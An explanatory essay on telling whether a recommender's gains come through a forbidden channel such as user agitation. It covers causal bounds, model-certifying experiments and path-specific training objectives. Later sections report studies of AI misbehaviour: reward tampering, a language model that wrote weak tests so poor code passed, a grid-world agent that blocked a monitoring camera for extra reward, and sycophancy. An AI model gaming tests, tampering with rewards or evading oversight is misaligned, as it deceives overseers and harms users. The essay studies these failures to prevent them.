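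The coaching gives a rough indication of how persuasive facts alone might be. After coaching, debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so we might expect a gain of about half a point. The debaters' measured gain was 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, which includes both half a point and zero.

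People may also trust a chatbot because they think machines are impartial. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested this by describing the AI as an expert, implying that it was human, or by making it sound more human. Neither change made it less persuasive, which counts against a channel that depends on people's attitudes towards AI.

#### Tone

The experiments most relevant to the platform's purposes vary emotion. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) used language models to add emotional framing to arguments, some of which contained fallacies. Readers' ability to identify the type of fallacy then fell by 14.5% on a standard score that counts both misses and false alarms. They found the emotional versions only slightly more convincing than the originals.

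Readers were also more convinced when they noticed no fallacy. Together, these findings are consistent with a forbidden channel, emotional tone → missed fallacy → conviction, but they don't establish it, because the researchers varied the tone and couldn't control who missed a fallacy. Someone who already agrees with an argument may both overlook its flaws and find it convincing, much as a hidden disposition causes both agitation and clicking in Model 3.

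#### Opinions and actions

What changes people's opinions may not change their actions, such as clicks. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the models used one of eight strategies, including emotional appeals, making a plan to act, and a combination of all the others. Conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points on average. Giving information about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing by only 16.2 points, the smallest effect of the eight, while the combined strategy raised it by 23.7.

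Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people how strongly they had experienced the psychological mechanism behind each strategy, and most strategies produced the intended experience. This is a useful check on the instructions, but it doesn't show that the experience caused anyone to sign. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, how much people said they had learned had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on opinions, but −0.15 with the effect on signing. A rule that forbids a channel therefore has to specify the outcome it applies to, because a message may change someone's opinion through evidence and their behavior through something else.

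*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that chatbots that agreed with their users made people's attitudes more extreme by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed them because of the validation. A company that removed the validation might lose users without making attitudes any less extreme.

All this evidence comes from studies, and participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People who expect persuasion may examine facts more closely and resist emotional appeals, so the balance between the channels could differ in ordinary use.

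### What the record can rule out on its own

If the platform can't run another experiment, it can still calculate the range of values that the effect through agitation could take. Statisticians call this partial identification. We define the effect under the new feed, as E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1,M(0))].

Only users whose mood differs between the two feeds can contribute to this effect. Such a user adds 1 if they click on the new feed but wouldn't have clicked on it in their old mood, and subtracts 1 if they don't click on it but would have in their old mood. The effect is the average over all users, so we can find its limits by working out how many users of each kind there could be.

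The upper limit assumes that everyone who clicks on the new feed does so only because their mood has changed. On the new feed, 42% of users are agitated and click. They could all have been calm on the old feed, where 80% were calm. Another 8% are calm and click, and they could all have been among the 20% who were agitated on the old feed. The largest possible effect is therefore 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50.

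The effect is lowest if as many people as possible fail to click because their mood changed. The 18% of users who are agitated and don't click could all have been calm on the old feed, and could all have clicked if they had stayed calm. Another 32% are calm and don't click, but those whose mood changed must have been agitated on the old feed, which limits them to 20% of all users. The lowest possible effect is therefore −(0.18 + 0.20) = −0.38.

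So agitation may have produced every click on the new feed, or it may have cost the platform clicks from 38% of its users. Assumptions narrow the range:

| Assumption | Effect through agitation, new feed |
|---|---|
| Only random assignment of the policy | −38 to 50 points |
| The new feed calms nobody | −18 to 40 points |
| It calms nobody, and agitation never stops anyone from clicking | 0 to 40 points |
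| Agitation comes first, with no hidden common cause on either feed | 10 to 50 points |

If the new feed calms nobody, the only users whose mood differs are the 40% who become agitated because of it. The upper limit of 40 is reached if they are all people who click, and the lower limit of −18 if they include all 18% who are agitated and don't click. The last row is the range from Robins and Richardson's method, which doesn't need a cross-world assumption.

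*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between informativeness and credibility, an idea associated with the economist Charles Manski. A stronger assumption gives a narrower range but also gives critics more to dispute. Even a fairly narrow range may not settle a verdict. In the platform's case, someone who accepts both assumptions in the third row still can't say whether the new policy breaks the rule.

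The data could be more helpful if agitation had risen only from 20% to 25% and the new feed had calmed nobody. Only 5% of users would then have a different mood on the new feed. Any effect through agitation would be limited to those users, so it could add at most 5 percentage points to clicks. This limit holds whatever hidden dispositions people have, and whether they became agitated before or after clicking. If clicks had still risen by 32 points, at least 27 of those points must have come through another channel. A regulator who tolerates an effect of up to 5 points through agitation could clear the platform without another experiment.

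The 5-point limit depends on the assumption that the feed calmed nobody. Without that assumption, all the users who were agitated on the old feed could have become calm while a different 25% became agitated. Then 45% of users would have a different mood, and the limit would be 45 points. Repeated trials on the same people, as Pearl proposed for aspirin, might give some sign of whether this happened.

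Bounds of this kind can show that a platform isn't exploiting agitation, but not that it is. A model like Model 3 can fit any record, so the range always includes zero unless the analyst adds an assumption that excludes such models. A platform that wants to show it isn't exploiting agitation can therefore do so by keeping the rise in agitation small.

### Choosing experiments until the models agree

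With only three models, it is easy to find an experiment that separates them. With thousands, an analyst needs a method. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, propose one that works as follows:

1. List every candidate model that fits the existing data.
2. Find the cheapest permitted experiment for which at least two candidates predict different results.
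3. Run it, and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no permitted experiment within a chosen cost limit would separate the candidates that remain.

If the true model is on the list, the procedure never discards it. Every candidate that remains when the procedure finishes must therefore agree with the true model about every permitted experiment within the limit, including those nobody has run. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this guarantee a certificate. Anyone can check whether the procedure has finished without knowing which model is true.

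The platform might begin by keeping everyone calm on the new feed. If 50% of users still click, Model 1 is ruled out. To distinguish Model 2 from Model 3, the platform could open an article automatically for everyone. On the new feed, this would leave 84% of users agitated in Model 2, where reading causes agitation, but only 60% in Model 3. A regulator who wants only a verdict could skip this step, because the new policy is acceptable in both models.

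Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that observational data can't provide such a certificate. If two candidate models fit the data, any method of analysis has a worst-case expected error of at least half the difference between their answers. They call this bound the observational floor. Suppose someone asks the platform's analyst what share of people would click on the new feed if everyone were calm. The answer is 20% in Model 1 and 50% in Model 3. An answer of 35% is off by 15 points under either model, and any other answer is further off under one of them. A larger dataset doesn't lower the floor as long as both models still fit it.

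#### A test on image classifiers

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on neural networks that classify images of three handwritten digits. If the first digit is less than 5, the network should answer whether the left-hand digit of the other two is 5 or more. Otherwise, it should answer the same question about the right-hand digit. In the original images, higher digits are close to red and lower ones close to green, so a network can get every answer right from either the shapes of the digits or their colours.

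Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers changed the colour or shape of a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape rule's 26% of the time, because the networks had learned to use colour.

The researchers then audited 18 networks on ten images each. They knew how the parts of each network fitted together, but not how it responded to shape and colour. They could recolour a digit or swap it for one of a different size, and they assigned bigger changes a higher penalty. On average, the procedure needed 13.6 interventions per image to produce a certificate, with a total penalty of 4.0. Choosing interventions completely at random, with the same stopping rule, gave a total penalty of 33.9. Khanzadeh and colleagues checked each certificate against every permitted intervention and found it correct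 whenever the true model was among the candidates.

When the true model isn't among the candidates, a certificate can be wrong without warning. The researchers built three networks that bypassed a unit that was important in every candidate model. On the original images, the candidates fitted these networks perfectly. They then allowed interventions that set the unit's value directly, along with larger changes to the images. In 97% of the runs, the procedure ended with a false certificate, because it had searched only for experiments where the candidates' predictions differed, and all the candidates made the same wrong prediction about the unit's effect.

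Checking twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates. The number of checks needed depends on how often the remaining candidates are wrong. If they are wrong about 10% of permitted interventions, an auditor needs about 30 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

The platform could make the same kind of mistake. Models 1, 2 and 3 all assume that a calming breathing exercise affects clicking only by changing mood. No experiment chosen to separate these models would test that assumption, because they all share it. The platform should therefore spend part of its budget on experiments for which every model on its list predicts the same result, such as giving the exercise to people who would have been calm anyway.

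An auditor of neural networks has another advantage over the platform, because a network gives the same response each time it receives the same image. The auditor can change one digit, observe the result, undo the change and try another. The platform has to run each experiment on a different group of people and compare the averages. Both models of the comment section could therefore remain on the list when the procedure stops, and the certificate would be correct but would not settle the verdict under the path-specific rule.

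## Training a system to ignore an unacceptable channel

A platform could train its recommender without rewarding it for agitating people, instead of finding out which channel an earlier policy used. Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives, a training method with this aim. The method changes how training scores each action, so that clicks produced through the forbidden channel no longer count. It does not determine whether past influence was acceptable.

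### Delicate states

A designer first divides the environment into a delicate part, which the system should not use as a means to an end, and a robust part, which it may influence freely. A delicate state, like beliefs and preferences, is subtle (hard to write a reward for) and easy to manipulate.

A state can be subtle even if everyone agrees on what would be good. Sometimes nobody can enforce the reward. For example, if the state is the code that computes the reward, a system could rewrite that code to remove the penalty for rewriting it. Sometimes the reward would be illegal, as when a trading system earns more by moving a share price. Designers may also leave a state alone to keep roles separate, much as judges may have to apply the law regardless of the political consequences.

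Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, like a puzzle box that random fumbling won't open. Farquhar and colleagues also compare such states to computer systems that are safe but not secure. If users must type a full command to delete a code repository, they are less likely to delete it by accident, but an attacker can type the command too. The method is meant for states that withstand accidents but not deliberate attacks.

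### How the objective scores an action

Training scores an action by the reward it would produce if the delicate state stayed as it would have been under a default action. In the running case, agitation is the delicate state and the old policy is the default. The new policy's score is therefore E[Y(1,M(0))], the click rate on the new feed if all users were as agitated as they would have been on the old one. Apart from a constant, this is the policy's path-specific effect along paths that avoid agitation.

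In the causal graph, the method cuts every arrow that carries the action's influence into the delicate state. No directed path then leads from the action through agitation to the score, so a system optimal for this score has no instrumental control incentive over agitation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention so that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. A system trained on the cut graph may still agitate people, but only as a by-product.

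Someone has to decide what the delicate state would have been by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate it:

| Default | How training sets the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulates how the state would develop under a trusted policy | Designers can simulate the whole system well |
| State baseline | Applies a rule for how the state usually changes | Designers know its natural course |
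| Fixed state | Keeps the state at its current value | The state changes little |

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as approximations. In every case, the incentive returns if the default depends, even indirectly, on the action that training is scoring. Using the state that the system's own policy would produce as the default turns the method back into ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward.

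The choice of default can change a decision. In Model 1, the new feed gains 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12 clicks per user under the policy baseline. If all users arrive calm, the gain under a fixed state is only 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. If the new feed cost the equivalent of 0.11 clicks per user, the platform would adopt it under the policy baseline and reject it under the fixed state.

### The barging task

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method in a small artificial world where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, beside a river. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward of its own but clears the path.

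An ordinary agent pushes the person aside, takes the short route and earns a reward of 10. The other agent's objective treats the person's position as a delicate state and fixes it at its current value. Training therefore scores the short route as if the person were still blocking it, even after a push, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route for a reward of 1. On a corrected scale that deducts 11 points for pushing, the ordinary agent scores −1 and the other agent scores 1.

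The agent still responds if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident. It then took the shorter route, since the path was clear. Its average reward rose to 1.43, and its average on the corrected scale was 0.9.

They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it could be a problem for a news feed. A recommender trained this way would have no incentive to make users angry, but once users were angry, it could show them what angry people click on, even if its own earlier recommendations had accidentally upset them.

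The objective also gives the agent no reason to protect the person. The agent avoids barging because it would gain nothing, so a small direct reward for barging could change its behaviour. Designers who want the system to avoid harming people have to add a penalty for harm, which is hard to write for a delicate state.

A related objection is that a path-specific score describes a world that won't exist, in which the new feed leaves everyone's mood unchanged. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) discusses oracles, AI systems that answer questions about the future, which can have a similar problem. To stop an oracle from steering events with its answers, one could ask it what would happen if nobody learned the answer. But somebody will learn it, so if the outcome depends on what that person believes, the oracle has described the wrong world. For a path-specific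 score, the mismatch doesn't matter if the platform uses the score only to choose a policy. It would matter if the platform also used the score to forecast traffic or decide how many moderators to hire.

### Slower drift in a simulated news feed

Farquhar and colleagues ran a second test in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, in which population-based training had made users' interests drift faster. They treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust because, in their view, a site shouldn't try to change what people like but may earn their loyalty through good service.

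They changed only the score that population-based training used to pick the best recommenders, so that it measured accuracy on default interests instead of users' actual ones. They used three versions of the default. The fixed state was users' original interests. The policy baseline was a simulation of how those interests would have changed if a recommender had chosen articles at random. The state baseline was based on the assumption that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step.

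Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in interests by a similar amount, with the policy baseline slowing it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

The drift didn't stop, because in this simulation showing people an article always makes them more interested in that type of article. Even a random recommender caused some drift. An accurate one caused more, because it kept showing people their favourite topics. Interests were therefore unstable, so removing the incentive to change them didn't protect them. The researchers also couldn't say how much drift would have been acceptable, because they didn't know what desirable changes in preference would look like.

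#### Why context swapping failed

Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy, context swapping. They trained many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moved every learner to another copy at each step. If a learner made its audience easier to predict, the next learner in that copy would then get the benefit.

Context swapping worked well in simple tests. In one, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating cost it half a point immediately and added a full point to the next round's reward. The agent was supposed to care only about the current round, so it should have defected, and it did with ordinary training. Population-based training often made it cooperate because it favoured agents that had raised their own next reward by cooperating. With context swapping, the extra point went to a rival, and cooperation fell to nearly its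 original level. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the drift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuited to the task. The copies all began with the same users, but their audiences grew apart, so a recommender that suited one audience could be wrong for the next.

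Farquhar and colleagues add that each learner eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. In their runs, swapping slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift in users' interests. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests drifted further.

Context swapping doesn't require a causal model of the user, but it can't separate one channel from another. A recommender that keeps changing audiences has less to gain from changing people's tastes, but also less to gain from building loyalty through good service. Swapping also wouldn't help the platform if a headline upset people and they clicked on it within the same visit, because the recommender would get those clicks before it changed audiences.

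### The same data, opposite decisions

Path-specific objectives can target a single channel, but to compute the score, a designer needs to know what users would have done if their mood had stayed the same. The platform's record doesn't contain this information.

Suppose the new policy costs 0.15 per user, measured in clicks, perhaps because the platform has to pay for better articles. The old policy has no such cost and scores 0.18. Two designers have the same record and use the same objective, with the old policy as the default, but one believes Model 1 and the other believes Model 2.

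| | Ordinary score of the new policy | Path-specific score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer who assumes Model 1 | 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 | Keep the old policy |
| Designer who assumes Model 2 | 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 | Adopt the new policy |

A designer who believed Model 3 would also adopt the new policy. The designers would disagree if the cost were between 0.12 and 0.32. Below 0.12 they would all adopt the new policy, and above 0.32 they would all reject it.

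Agreement at a low cost shows that the objective is more lenient than the rules against agitation. If the new policy were free, a designer who assumed Model 1 would adopt it because it earns 0.30 even without the extra agitation. Yet in Model 1, 20 of the 32 extra points still come through agitation. The objective doesn't count agitation as a reason to choose a policy, but it allows a policy that agitates people if other reasons make it worth choosing.

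A designer who assumes Model 1 when Model 2 is true gives up a harmless policy worth an extra 0.17 clicks per user. A designer who makes the opposite mistake adopts a feed that is worth its cost only because it agitates people. The mathematical guarantee holds for the second designer's graph, in which agitation doesn't lead to clicks, but not for the real users. Deploying the feed wouldn't reveal the mistake, since every model predicts the same figures.

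A designer who is unsure which model is right could average the scores. If p is the probability of Model 1 and the only alternative is Model 2, the average score of the new policy is 0.35 − 0.20p, which is above 0.18 as long as p is below 0.85. A more cautious designer could use the lowest score under any model that fits the record. If the designer assumes only that the platform assigned the policy at random, the lowest possible value of E[Y(1,M(0))] is zero, so this method would reject the new policy even if it were free.

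Researchers have found a similar difficulty when people adapt to an algorithm's decisions. For example, a lender might want applicants to improve their finances without encouraging them to manipulate their credit scores. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), designing a rule that rewards genuine improvement and discourages gaming is equivalent to identifying the underlying causal model. The survey also describes algorithms that try different decision rules and observe how people respond. Each trial is an intervention, so it provides new causal evidence. The platform could likewise run experiments to distinguish between its models before computing a path-specific score.

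### When designers know the graph

In some applications, such as simulations, the designers know the causal graph because they wrote the system's equations. They can also rerun a simulation from an earlier moment, which is usually impossible with people. They run the old policy, record how each simulated user's mood develops, and then run the new policy with the same random numbers and the recorded moods. This gives them Y(1,M(0)) directly.

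Farquhar and colleagues rely on this advantage to compute effects that experiments can't identify because of recanting witnesses.

A program's own reward code is another favourable case, because engineers can trace which processes can alter it and may be able to isolate it well enough that accidental changes are unlikely. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals against reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, are special cases of their method. One proposal evaluates future states with a frozen copy of the current reward function, so an agent gains nothing by rewriting the function, because the rewritten version is never used to score its plans.

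Human minds are a much harder case because nobody wrote their equations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a real setting into variables, and that beliefs and other psychological states are hard to observe. A platform could build simulated users, but it would have to decide whether agitation makes them click. Either way, it could fit the simulation exactly to its before-and-after record. The path-specific score would be precise for the simulated users but could still be wrong for the real ones.

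In their news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues knew that interests affected clicks because the equations specified that effect. The results show that the method can reduce drift when its causal assumptions are correct, but the simulation didn't test what happens when they are wrong.

### Methods that need less of the graph

Some related methods avoid modelling the user's mind by removing a wider range of incentives. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum competition between predictors, in which one can gain only what the others lose. Making people easier to predict then can't raise the predictors' combined score. This could help with a recommender scored on its predictions, but not with one rewarded for each click.

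#### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method for training agents that act over many steps. Training is myopic because it scores each action only on its immediate reward. To make the agent useful over longer periods, an overseer adds approval for actions that seem likely to help in the future. The overseer has to give this approval without seeing what the action led to.

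The proof about the method's incentives also uses a causal graph, but the graph shows little more than the order of events and which rewards count. Later rewards don't enter the score for the current action, so no path leads from the action through a later state to that score. The agent therefore has no incentive to control later states, whatever the psychology of the people it affects.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass them. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate, high-quality tests.

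For a news feed, MONA's effect depends on the length of a step. If each step is one visit, MONA removes the incentive to upset people today so that they return tomorrow, but not the incentive to upset them so that they click during the same visit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. A single flattering reply can earn a high reward immediately, so MONA can't prevent it.

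The overseer must also decide what to approve. An overseer who believes Model 1 would withhold approval from a provocative headline because its clicks come from anger, while one who believes Model 2 might approve it as relevant news. The overseer then has to answer the causal question that the designer would otherwise answer in drawing the graph. Basing approval on the clicks that follow would avoid relying on the overseer's judgement but would restore the incentive to plan for those clicks, and at the extreme MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

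*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines how much MONA depends on the quality of approval. It uses a grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole but can collect extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the results released with the original study, an agent with ordinary training exploited the camera in 91.5% of runs. An agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

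Heath then replaced perfect approval with approval from trained classifiers. The best version never exploited the camera either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, mostly because it failed to complete the task. Its lack of cheating is therefore poor evidence of safety. Longer training might have helped, since this version had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study.

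#### Removing feedback from all consequences

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, go further and rule out rewarding a predictor for any consequence of its deployment. They call such training consequence-invariant. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its training can penalise it for predicting the future badly but not for causing a future that someone dislikes. Developers may not choose between versions of the predictor by how well each performs after release. They can add what happened to a later predictor's dataset, but only as ordinary evidence about the world.

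This blocks feedback through good service as well as through agitation, so it requires no list of forbidden channels. But a platform still has to choose a feed, and it might use the predictor to estimate what each policy would do. Bengio and colleagues leave such decisions to separate code with explicit criteria, including a check on the predicted risk of harm. If one criterion forbids gaining clicks through agitation, the predictor has to estimate how many clicks the new feed would get without the extra agitation.

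Suppose the predictor initially assigns a probability of 30% to Model 1 and 70% to Model 3, and its only relevant evidence is the platform's record. The record doesn't change these probabilities, so the predictor's best estimate is 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.44. This estimate accurately reflects its uncertainty, although the true figure is 0.30 in Model 1 and 0.50 in Model 3. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, and approving the new feed based on this estimate could be such a mistake.
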